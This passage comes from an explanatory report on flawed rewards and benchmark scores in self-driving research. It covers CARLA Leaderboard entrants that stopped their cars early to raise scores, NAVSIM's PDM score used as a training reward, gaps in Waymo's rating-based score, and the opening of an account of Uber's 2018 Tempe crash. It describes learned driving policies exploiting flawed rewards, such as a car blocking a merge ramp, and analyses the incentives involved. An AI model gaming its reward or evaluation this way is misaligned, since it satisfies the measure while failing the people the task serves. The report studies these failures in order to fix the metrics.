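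The method also depends on a good reference driver, because the penalty discourages departures from that driver's behaviour, whether they are loopholes or real improvements. If the reference driver had the inertia problem, staying stopped once it had stopped, the penalty would help to preserve that fault.

### How far the ramp result carries

Both teams set out to produce reward hacking. Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards, and Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings until the unpenalised policies exploited the flaw. Their results show that a plausible reward can make a car block a ramp, but not how often ordinary development produces such behaviour. Even with deliberate flaws, four of the nine rewards in the original study did no harm.

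The reward in the merge also differs from most driving rewards because it averages the speeds of all the cars. A robotaxi rewarded only for its own speed would gain nothing by stopping on a ramp, so the result applies more directly to fleets that serve traffic as a whole, like the altruistic cars in the route-choice simulations.

In the week of 14 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Nearly 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes five days of tests, with some controllers designed by hand from mathematical models and others built with AI. Two of Flow's developers, Eugene Vinitsky and Alexandre Bayen, worked on the learned controllers.

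The aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes and the drivers behind brake harder. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb part of a wave by slowing gently. According to Jang and colleagues, the automation controlled only the car's speed. A central planner sent each car a target speed based on traffic data about three minutes old, covering stretches of road of 500 to 800 m.

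The researchers trained the controllers in a single-lane simulation. A lead car repeated a speed pattern recorded on the highway. A car driven by a learned controller followed it, and 24 human-like cars followed that one. According to the team's summary, reproduced in *scaling up reinforcement learning for traffic smoothing*, the training aimed to maximise energy efficiency while keeping traffic moving and driving safely around people.

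Keeping traffic moving is an essential part of that aim. A reward for low fuel use alone would favour stopping in the lane, since a stationary car burns little or no fuel and the cars stuck behind it burn little more. This would be the same problem as the blocked ramp, where the reward was for mean speed.

In simulation, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fuel savings of over 15% in large stop-and-go waves. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of the Berkeley researchers' blog post, reports that road tests "suggest" energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. It is hard to attribute any saving on the road to the learned controllers, because rush-hour traffic changes from day to day and the trial ran several kinds of controller. The automated cars were also sparser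 on the road, at an expected 1–3% of traffic according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), compared with about 4% in the simulation.

If the saving is real, it shows that a learned policy can benefit other drivers without exploiting its reward, at least when the reward covers both fuel and traffic flow and a person is at the wheel. It is weaker evidence about merging, because the training simulation had one lane and no ramps and so could not show whether smoother highway traffic made it harder for drivers to join.

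The choice of measure matters for the hand-designed controllers too. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* evaluates its controller, which involves no learning, by how much each car's speed varies along its path. A car that never moves has no variation in speed, so this measure must also be paired with a measure of whether people arrive.

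## How stopping early raised scores on the CARLA Leaderboard

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark for self-driving software, ranks entrants by multiplying a safety measure by the distance covered, so a parked car scores zero. But under the rules it used from 2023 until early 2025, a car that frequently crashed got its best score by driving the first kilometre or two of a much longer route and then stopping for good.

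Entrants submit their software, and the organisers run it in the CARLA simulator on secret routes. According to CARLA, the routes pass through motorways, towns and countryside, in sunshine, rain, fog and darkness, with staged scenarios such as a lane merge or an emergency vehicle needing to pass. Entrants can practise on public routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 20 routes in a simulated town called Town13 average 12.39 km and contain about 100 scenarios each.

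### The driving score

The main metric for each route is:

driving score = route completion × infraction factor

Route completion is a percentage. The infraction factor starts at 1, and in version 2.0 of the rules each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The overall score is the average of the route scores.

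The multipliers in the table come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. The last column comes from *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which replaced the multipliers with coefficients in a different formula, explained below.

| Infraction | Multiplier (2.0) | Coefficient (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
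| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Scenario time-out | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Some scenarios can block a car indefinitely. After four minutes, the simulator releases the car and applies the time-out penalty. In version 2.0, this penalty is only slightly milder than the one for hitting a fixed object, but a car that waits still scores higher than one that hits the obstacle. The simulator also compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic and applies any penalty for slowness each time the car completes a quarter of the route.

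A car that takes no action for 180 simulated seconds counts as blocked, and the simulator ends the route. The simulator also ends the route if the car strays more than 30 m from it or takes too long to finish. None of these endings carries a penalty multiplier, so the car keeps its score and loses only the chance to complete more of the route. If standing still counts as taking no action, a car waiting in a blocking scenario could have its route ended a minute before the scenario releases it.

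CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* contains the same multiplying formula but no speed penalty. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SimLingo* that most systems therefore drove very slowly, which gave them more time to react. Version 2.0 added a penalty for driving slowly, but not for stopping permanently.

### The best place to stop

Suppose a car commits r infractions per kilometre at a steady rate, and each multiplies its score by p. If it stops after d km of an L km route, its score is:

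score = 100 × (d / L) × p^(rd)

The logarithm of the score rises with ln d and falls with distance at a constant rate, so its slope is 1/d + r ln p. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping distance:

d = −1 / (r ln p)

With one vehicle collision per kilometre (p = 0.6, r = 1), a car gets its highest score by stopping after 1.96 km. On a 12.39 km route, stopping there scores about 5.8 out of 100, while finishing scores about 0.2. These numbers are only an illustration, since real collisions aren't evenly spaced. If collisions came at random at the same average rate, the best fixed distance to drive before stopping would be 2.5 km.

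The second kilometre doubles the distance and multiplies the infraction factor by 0.6, so the score rises by a fifth. The third increases the distance by only half and multiplies the factor by 0.6 again, so the score falls by a tenth. Each later kilometre lowers the score by a larger fraction than the one before.

The formula for the best stopping distance does not include the route length L, which helps entrants choose a stopping point for secret routes. Past infractions don't matter either, because they reduce the score for stopping and for continuing by the same proportion, so the car only has to measure how far it has driven. On a 12 km route, the car would also stop before completing the first quarter, which is before any penalty for slowness could apply.

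Finishing is better than stopping early only if the best stopping distance is longer than the route. For vehicle collisions, this is true when the car has fewer than about two per route.

### The same car with and without the trick

Zimmerlin and colleagues derived the same result for a mixture of infractions. They combined all the multipliers into a single infraction factor per kilometre, which they estimated at 0.43 for their own system. On a 10.3 km route, a car with that factor scores best by stopping after 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the route. Stopping early would raise the score of any system with a factor below 0.907, which is equivalent to hitting more than about one vehicle every 5 km. Because both inputs were estimates, the team set their car to stop after 1.5 km.

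Their system, TransFuser++ (TF++), learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. The researchers tested TF++ on the long Town13 routes, with and without the early stop, and averaged the results of three evaluations.

| System | Stopped early | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score | Normalised score |
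|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, trained on all towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| TF++, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 | about 2.1 |
| TF++, trained without Town13 | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| TF++, trained without Town13 | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 | about 1.3 |
| PDM-Lite | No | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 | 61.55 |

Stopping early multiplied the driving score of the version trained on all towns by about five, although it drove no better. Without the early stop, the version trained without Town13 scored slightly higher than the version trained on all towns. The gap of 0.12 may be chance, but the version trained on all towns completed 18 percentage points more of the route without scoring higher.

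The last column shows the researchers' proposed remedy, a normalised driving score. It multiplies route completion by the infraction factor per kilometre instead of the factor for the whole drive. (The two approximate values are products of the reported averages.) At a steady rate of infractions, this score is:

normalised score = 100 × (d / L) × p^r

The exponent no longer contains d, so the score rises in a straight line until the car reaches its destination. In the example with one collision per kilometre, stopping at 2 km scores 9.7 and finishing scores 60. A score of 60 is high for a car that has hit a dozen vehicles, so Zimmerlin and colleagues reduced every multiplier to a fifth of its value. The car in the example would then score 12 for finishing.

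### Which entrants stopped on purpose

Zimmerlin and colleagues also listed results from the Leaderboard's secret routes, including their own entry in the 2024 competition:

| Entry | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarLLaVA | 6.9 | 18.1% | 0.42 |
| TF++ | 5.6 | 11.8% | 0.47 |
| Kyber-E2E | 3.5 | 8.5% | 0.50 |
| LRM | 1.2 | 9.6% | 0.31 |

No entry completed a fifth of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that all the good entries must have ended their drives early, "either explicitly or implicitly". Two of them, TF++ and CarLLaVA, are documented to have done so explicitly. CarLLaVA won the 2024 track for cars without a detailed map.

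Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, described how their car tracked the distance it had travelled and stopped once it passed a set limit. It waited until the steering was nearly straight, because a car that stopped in the middle of a junction might be hit by others. They tried several limits on the official server:

| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
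| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

With the shortest limit, CarLLaVA would have scored below TF++, which scored 5.18 on the same track. But the scores are noisy. When Renz and colleagues submitted the 2,100 m version three more times after the deadline, it averaged 5.87 with a standard deviation of 0.81, and the 2,400 m version averaged almost the same. The winning margin was therefore partly luck. Zimmerlin and colleagues also saw scores for identical software differ by more than a point between submissions, and technical problems kept their entry from running on every route.

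Kyber-E2E, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, is a less clear case. It won the 2023 track for cars with a map while completing only 5.3% of the distance. Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, traced many of its halts to perception errors. In bad weather, for example, it sometimes mistook a green light for a red one and waited indefinitely.

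Their tests in Town13 show that getting stuck by accident can also help the score. The submitted system completed 39% of the distance and scored 1.99. An altered version, listed as "NoProcess", got stuck on every route after completing 8.6% on average, and scored 2.45. It hit about one vehicle per route, compared with four for the submitted system, largely because it had less time to hit any. Low route completion alone is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate strategy to stop early.

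When the CARLA team announced version 2.1 of the leaderboard in March 2025, it wrote that participants had learned over time that they could score well by ending the simulation after a certain percentage of the route. The team objected that participants were now trying to find the best moment to stop instead of improving the driving.

The CarLLaVA and TF++ teams added the early stop as a separate rule after working out what the scoring formula rewarded. Their policies did not learn it. Both imitate PDM-Lite, which tries to finish its routes, and neither trained on the driving score. The effect was the same as if a policy had found the loophole during training, but it was easier to see because both teams described the rule openly.

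### The revised formula

Version 2.1 replaces repeated multiplication with a sum:

infraction factor = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

One vehicle collision gives a factor of 1 / 1.7 = 0.59, nearly the same as before. Ten give 1 / 8 = 0.125, whereas in version 2.0 they gave 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006. For the illustrative car with one vehicle collision per kilometre on a 12.39 km route, the two versions compare as follows:

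| Distance before stopping | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 km | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 4 km | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 8 km | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| 12.39 km (finished) | 0.2 | 10.3 |

If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, driving further now always raises its score, but the gains soon become small. The car earns half of its final score in the first 1.2 km, and the last 4.4 km add about half a point.

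The CARLA team wrote that stopping early would "no longer be valid". That is true if the stopping distance is fixed in advance, but not if the car can decide whether to stop based on its collisions so far. If the illustrative car's collisions came at random, it would drive the first 3 km without one about 5% of the time. It would then score 24.2 by stopping, compared with 13.7 if it finished the route with nine collisions, about its usual rate. The car would have to detect its own collisions, but the rules allow a motion sensor, which should register most of them.

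The new formula also makes each additional infraction take a smaller share of the score from a car that already has many. In version 2.0, hitting a pedestrian always halved the score. In version 2.1, it halves the score of a car with no earlier infractions but takes only 11% off the score of a car that has already hit ten vehicles.

The way the score weighs progress against harm is also still questionable. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, while a car that drives 40% of the route faultlessly and then stops safely scores 40. Most people would presumably reverse that order, as they would in the audit's comparison of a crashed car with a parked one. The score doesn't depend on the car's speed when it hit the pedestrian or on passenger comfort. Journey time affects it only through the speed penalty and the time limits.

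### Scores since the revision

The Leaderboard's test server closed in June 2024, according to *SimLingo*, and was still inactive when Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) ran their tests for *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. They used the long Town13 routes instead, with the revised formula and no early stopping. TF++ completed 39% of the distance, had 1.65 collisions per kilometre and scored 4.44. Zimmerlin and colleagues had measured a score of 1.08 with the old formula for a version of TF++ that had likewise not trained in Town13, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the formula. CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two formulas for this reason.

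Koran and colleagues then gave TF++ an extra input, a collision-risk estimate calculated by a separate network from recent video. After five more rounds of training, the score rose to 5.07. The gain was statistically significant in a route-by-route comparison of the two systems (p = 0.016), but the car still had 1.61 collisions per kilometre.

A version trained from scratch with the same input drove further, completing 46% of the distance, and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre, at 1.58. But it scored only 4.88, because it committed more infractions of other kinds. An engineer who ranked the two by driving score would choose the one that crashed more often. That may be the right choice if the other infractions were serious, but the coefficients in the table determine how much each infraction counts, and CARLA's page gives no reason for their values.

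### Why short routes hide the effect

Many researchers have moved to shorter tests. *ETA* (2025) explains that scores on the long routes were too low to tell methods apart easily. Bench2Drive, the set of 220 CARLA routes on which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured stationary time, avoids this problem by making each route about 150 m long, with a single scenario. Its driving score works almost the same way as the Leaderboard's but leaves out the penalty for driving slowly, which a separate efficiency metric covers.

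Under the old formula, a car gains from stopping early only if it would otherwise hit more than about two vehicles per route. On Bench2Drive's 150 m routes, that would take 13 collisions per kilometre, so entrants have no reason to stop early and the flaw in the formula does not show.

Short routes also make it harder to see how often a car fails. Suppose a car hits another vehicle in one scenario out of 20. On Bench2Drive, it would score 100 on 19 out of every 20 routes and 60 on the other, for an average of 98. On a Town13 route with 100 scenarios, the same car would have five collisions and score 7.8 under the old formula, or 22 under the new one.

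Zimmerlin and colleagues' results show a drop of this kind within one town. They cut Town13 into 400 short routes with one scenario each, and a basic version of TF++ that had not trained in that town scored 85 on them. A stronger version, also trained without Town13, scored 1.08 on the full routes when it did not stop early. The short routes had no penalty for slowness, but that can explain only a small part of the difference.

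In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) choose the metric by route length. They report the normalised score on the long Town13 routes and the official driving score on Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2, a set of 36 easier routes of about 1.5 km. Their planner, like PDM-Lite, gets other road users' positions from the simulator instead of cameras.

| System | Bench2Drive, driving score | Town13, normalised score |
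|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 84.2 | 4.9 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 28.6 |
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 61.6 |

The two columns are scored with different formulas, so only the gaps between systems are worth comparing across them. PDM-Lite's score is 15% higher than TF++'s on Bench2Drive and more than 12 times as high on the long routes.

Bench2Drive also uses routes in towns that the systems have usually seen in training, so it doesn't measure how well they drive in unfamiliar ones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed Town13 from the training data, PlanT 2.0's normalised score there fell from 28.6 to 13.4.

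## Training planners on the PDM score

Researchers who compete on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, often train their planners on the score that ranks them, which neither of the teams that stopped their cars early on the CARLA Leaderboard did. A flaw in the score's formula can then shape a planner's driving even if nobody has noticed it.

### How NAVSIM scores a path

For each test scene, a planner receives camera images and the car's recent motion from one moment of a recorded drive, and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulation then moves the car along that path. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does (Ma, Chen and colleagues, *CARE-Drive*, 2026). The main test set contains 12,146 scenes.

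The Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score, runs from 0 to 1, although most papers multiply it by 100:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

The extended version has more terms:

extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

| Term | What it measures | PDM score | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault | Multiplied | Multiplied |
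| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | Multiplied | Multiplied |
| DDC | Driving in the right direction | Absent | Multiplied |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | Absent | Multiplied |
| EP | Progress | Averaged | Averaged |
| TTC | Keeping a safe time-to-collision | Averaged | Averaged |
| C, HC | Comfort | Averaged | Averaged |
| LK | Keeping to the lane | Absent | Averaged |
| EC | Consistency between successive plans | Absent | Averaged |

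Progress is relative to a rule-based planner, also called PDM, which gave the score its name. Suppose that planner would cover 40 m in the four seconds. A cautious path that covers 24 m has a progress of 0.6, and a fast one that covers 38 m has 0.95. If both pass every other check, their PDM scores are:

cautious: (5 × 0.6 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.833

fast: (5 × 0.95 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.979

The table adds a parked car and two ways in which the fast path could go wrong.

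| Path | PDM score | Extended score |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0.583 | 0.688 |
| Cautious | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Fast, road clear | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| Fast, fails the time-to-collision check | 0.563 | 0.672 |
| Fast, causes a collision | 0 | 0 |

A near miss makes the fast path score slightly less than staying parked, and a collision reduces its score to zero. The loss is limited to the score for one four-second path, however badly the collision would have hurt someone. A planner that cannot be sure of the outcome has to weigh this loss against the likely gain. If the fast path has a probability q of causing a collision and is otherwise clean, its expected PDM score is 0.979 × (1 − q), which exceeds the cautious path's 0.833 whenever q is below 15%. The extended score gives progress less weight, which lowers this threshold to 11%. When the choice is between staying parked and making full progress,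 the thresholds are 42% under the PDM score and 31% under the extended score.

Extended scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extended score of 76.7 for TransFuser, an older planner. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.0, although both papers list identical results for every term.

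### Why planners train on the score

A recording shows only one path for each scene, the human driver's. A planner trained by imitation can copy that path but learns little about how much worse the alternatives would have been. The PDM score can rate any path. Because it assumes that other vehicles don't react, calculating it requires only their recorded positions and a map, with no need to generate new camera images.

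Li and colleagues drew up a fixed list of 16,384 four-second paths and scored every path in every training scene. With about 103,000 scenes, this produces some 1.7 billion scores, which the program can calculate once and reuse. Training then raises the probability of paths that score above the average for their scene and lowers the probability of the rest. The planner never copies the human driver's path in a scene, although the researchers built the list by grouping similar paths from recorded driving.

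Other teams use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The planner proposes a small group of paths for a scene, the program scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every path scores the same, the planner learns nothing from that group. The parked, cautious, clear fast and crashing paths in the table have an average PDM score of 0.60. Training on them as a group would make the cautious and clear fast paths more likely, parking slightly less likely and the crash much less likely.

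Researchers test planners on scenes held back from training. This reveals whether a planner has memorised the training scenes, but not whether it exploits the scoring formula, because the same formula scores both sets.

### Adding progress and comfort to a safety reward

Li and colleagues tested what each part of the extended score contributes by training their planner with only the safety terms, then with progress added, then with comfort as well. All results are out of 100.

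| Measure | Safety only | With progress | With comfort too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.6 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Drivable area | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Driving direction | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Traffic lights | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Time-to-collision | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Lane keeping | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Progress | 63.3 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Comfort | 79.8 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Consistency | 24.5 | 49.8 | 77.2 |
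| Extended score | 72.0 | 82.4 | 85.3 |

The extended score would be expected to rise, because a planner trained without progress or comfort does worse on a score that includes them. The safety terms are more informative because they were in the reward from the start. Most of them hardly changed, but the collision term fell each time, going from 98.6 to 97.8 out of 100 overall. That drop is equivalent to about 100 more scenes with a collision in the test set, and the planner with the highest total score collided most. Some of the drop may be chance. Two training runs of the full version differed by 0.2 points in their total scores, and the paper does not give the spread for each term.

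Adding progress to the reward also made the driving much smoother, even though the reward did not yet include a comfort term. Many paths can be equally safe, so a reward for safety alone does not favor any one of them, and the planner may switch between them as it replans. The weights imply that smoother driving contributed almost as much as progress to the increase from 72.0 to 82.4.

The final reward adds a penalty of 0.2 when a new plan departs too sharply from the previous one. This penalty raised the planner's consistency score from 53.8 to 77.2 but lowered its progress score from 89.3 to 84.1. The total score rose by about one point.

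On ordinary scenes, the version of the planner trained on the score itself scored 85.3. A version that learned from human paths scored slightly higher, at 86.2, with fewer collisions and more progress. Training on the score helped more on Navhard, a set of unusual and dangerous scenes. Li and colleagues' planner scored 45.5 there, while GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that learned partly from human driving, scored 41.7. But the headline results of 85.3 and 45.5 come from different settings, because on Navhard the researchers let their planner choose from only half of its list of paths. With the full list it scored 43.4 on Navhard, and with the half list it scored 82.0 on ordinary scenes.

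### Gaps in a score based on human ratings

Human ratings are an alternative to a hand-written formula. In Waymo's open dataset for end-to-end driving, people have rated up to three paths for each test scene, and a planner's path scores well if it is close to a highly rated one. Researchers at the carmaker Li Auto and two universities trained a planner on this score. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identified two ways a planner could exploit the score.

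The score checks a path only at three and five seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s could pass through the right places at 30 m and 50 m but swerve out of its lane between them without affecting its score. The score also compares the path with each rated path and keeps the best result. A planner could learn to match whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy, without learning why the raters liked it.

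Lu and colleagues changed the training reward and left the official test as it was. They checked the path at every second from one to five, and replaced the maximum with a weighted average over the rated paths:

score at time a = sum over rated paths p of (wₚ × yₚ × dₚ,ₐ)

wₚ = exp(τ × yₚ) / sum over all rated paths q of exp(τ × y_q)

Here yₚ is the human rating of path p, and dₚ,ₐ falls as the planner's position at time a moves away from that path. The constant τ controls how strongly the average favours the best-rated path. With ratings of 9, 7 and 4 and τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. A planner that matches the first path exactly but is far from the other two scores 9 under the maximum and 5.1 under the weighted average. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving its path.

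The table gives the official score on 100 recorded sequences held back from training. For comparison, the human drivers' paths average 8.13 across the labelled scenes.

| Training reward | Official score |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.70 |
| Unmodified score | 7.99 |
| Maximum, five time points | 7.97 |
| Weighted average, two time points, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Weighted average, five time points, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
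| Weighted average, five time points, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |
| Plain average, five time points | 7.83 |

The changes to the reward account for 0.22 of the total gain of 0.52. All of that 0.22 seems to come from replacing the maximum, since the extra time points made no difference on their own. But the official test could hardly have shown a benefit from the extra points, because it still scores paths only at three and five seconds. A planner that stopped swerving at four seconds would get no credit. Measuring the paths between those times would have been a better test.

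The paper does not show a planner exploiting either gap. The gain of 0.22 is probably somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues chose both τ and when to stop training using the same 100 sequences on which they report the result. In one of their comparisons, a planner's score kept rising on the training scenes while it fell on the others. They describe this as a sign of reward hacking, but with only 338 training sequences, ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

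If raters liked both a path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, a planner cannot be close to both, and averaging may reward a path between them. This could be why the plain average, which weights all the rated paths equally, did worse than the unmodified score.

### Progress first, or progress only when safe

Ye and colleagues found that training on the PDM score can lower it. They started from AutoDrive-P³, an imitation-trained planner that scored 87.8. After three passes through the training data with the PDM score as the planning reward, its progress had risen from 81.7 to 88.8, but its score had dropped to 85.7 because it collided and left the road more often. They argue that driving further is the easiest way for the planner to raise its score, so it learns that first and starts to become safer again only once progress stops improving.

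They treated this as a useful first stage. In the second stage, a path that collides or leaves the road receives no planning reward. Any other path receives its collision and road terms, plus up to 1 for ending near the point the human driver reached. The table compares this order with the alternatives.

| Training order | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time-to-collision | Progress | PDM score |
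|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM score only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety first | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Progress first | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

Putting progress first gave the best score and took five passes through the data, half as many as putting safety first. But it did worse than safety first on all three safety terms, and its higher score came entirely from progress. Human drivers score 87.5 for progress on this test, so the planner was already making slightly more progress than people do.

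Ye and colleagues also tried including time-to-collision in the second stage. All three safety terms improved a little, but progress fell to 86.9 and the PDM score to 91.2. They rejected this version as too conservative, although it drove almost as far as the human drivers. They might have kept it if the PDM score gave less weight to progress.

The endpoint reward probably does little to preserve progress. If its distances are in metres, a path earns the full reward for ending within 20 m of the human driver's endpoint. A human driving at 4 m/s covers 16 m in four seconds, so a car that never moved would also earn the full reward. Progress more likely survives because training also penalises the planner for departing from the policy it had learned by the end of the first stage. When Ye and colleagues removed this penalty, training collapsed. The penalty is much like the one that prevented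 the blocked ramp by penalising departures from a reference driver.

Ma and colleagues, from the carmaker Chery, add a bonus for progress only if a path passes the collision, road, time-to-collision and comfort checks:

reward = PDM score + λ × EP × (2 − EP)

A path that fails any check gets only its PDM score. With λ = 1, the cautious path in the earlier example earns 1.67 and the clear fast path 1.98, while the near miss stays at 0.56. This scheme encourages more risk under uncertainty, although it looks like a safer way to reward speed. A parked car still earns 0.58 and a collision 0, but full progress now earns 2 instead of 1. The collision probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score therefore rises from 42% to 71%.

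The bonus made almost no difference. It raised the PDM score from 88.74 to 88.84 in a single training run, and doubling it lowered the score to 88.72. When the researchers compared complete versions of their system, the margins of error were several tenths of a point, so a gain of 0.1 could easily be chance.

They also tried subtracting an extra penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, but neither of two versions reduced the average of these failures. One version cut the number of scenes with a collision from 204 to 201 but raised the number in which the car left the road from 497 to 522. The PDM score already gives zero to most paths that collide or leave the road, so the extra penalty may have added little new information.

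These adjustments have small effects compared with getting a car to move at all. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that starts with 128 possible paths, all with equal weight, and repeatedly reweights them as it predicts how other drivers will respond. Its reward combines weighted terms for progress and comfort with penalties for collisions and small gaps. Before the first round, the planner picks a slow, safe path and scores 61.9 out of 100 in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. After one round it scores 89.9. Progress rises from 47.0 to 86.7 and comfort from 65.7 to 90.0, while the collision score falls from 99.3 to 98.0. Nine more rounds add only one point. All the reward terms take effect in the first round, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding progress, but safety cannot explain the gain because the collision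 score fell.

### Scores and longer simulated drives

In a closed-loop simulation, the car follows its own plan, observes the new situation and plans again, so small errors can accumulate over a series of plans, which a four-second test cannot show. Li and colleagues ran their planner in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs camera images from real recordings. HUGSIM's score multiplies the share of the route completed by a combination of terms for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort.

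| Planner | Navhard | HUGSIM, easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, trained by imitation | 23.1 | 52.8 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 8.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.7 | 57.8 | 35.2 | 16.2 | 5.8 |
| Li and colleagues' planner | 45.5 | 66.9 | 37.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 |

Li and colleagues' planner did best of the three on Navhard and at every level of difficulty in HUGSIM, which they take as evidence that it had not simply learned to hack the score. GTRS-Dense scored almost twice as much as LTF on Navhard, but LTF beat it on HUGSIM's hard and extreme drives. LTF also completed more of the hard routes than the other two, 37% compared with 32% for Li and colleagues' planner and 24% for GTRS-Dense. HUGSIM reuses four of the PDM score's terms, so it tests whether good plans produce a good drive, but not whether the formula leaves out something important.

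Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *RAPiD*, offer more direct evidence that a score of this kind can improve a longer drive. They trained a network to predict a modified PDM score, with more emphasis on safety margins and comfort, and used it to choose among 32 paths at each step of a nuPlan drive. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the overall score from 79.2 to 82.1 and the collision term from 93.9 to 95.5, and slightly improved progress. Using more than 32 paths brought no further gain. The researchers suggest that the network is more likely to pick a path whose score it has overestimated when there are more to choose from.

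When other traffic could react, the complete system still scored slightly below the slower planner it had learned from, 82.0 against 82.9 on one test set. It had fewer collisions but made less progress. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap to the modified reward, although the new planner also generates paths differently. A reader who cares more about collisions than progress might still prefer the new planner.

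The rule-based PDM planner scores 92 on routine nuPlan drives but only 42 on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult situations such as crash sites, parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, it cannot change lanes. If a van blocks the lane, the planner stops behind it. NAVSIM uses the same planner as its standard for progress, so a car that also stops there would presumably lose few or no points for progress, even if the next lane were free.

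Closed-loop scores depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Distelzweig and colleagues compared their planner with SPDM, which generates the same candidate paths but assumes that other vehicles will hold their speed. On interPlan's lane changes, SPDM scored 84.1 and their planner 81.2 when the traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model. When they replaced that traffic with a learned model meant to behave more like human drivers, SPDM fell to 63.4 and their planner to 70.0.

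## Smooth rides against emergency braking in Uber's 2018 crash

Comfort terms in planner scores discourage hard braking, which a car occasionally needs to save a life. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software had tracked her for 5.6 seconds and never braked hard. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

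Uber's engineers set the car's braking rules by hand rather than training a policy to maximise a reward. They chose how long the car should wait before braking hard and how sharply it could brake. Those choices still determined how strongly the system avoided unnecessary braking, as the weights in a reward function would.

### The last six seconds

The car was a modified Volvo XC90 on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The speed limit was 45 mph, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. Radar detected her first, and after that the labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

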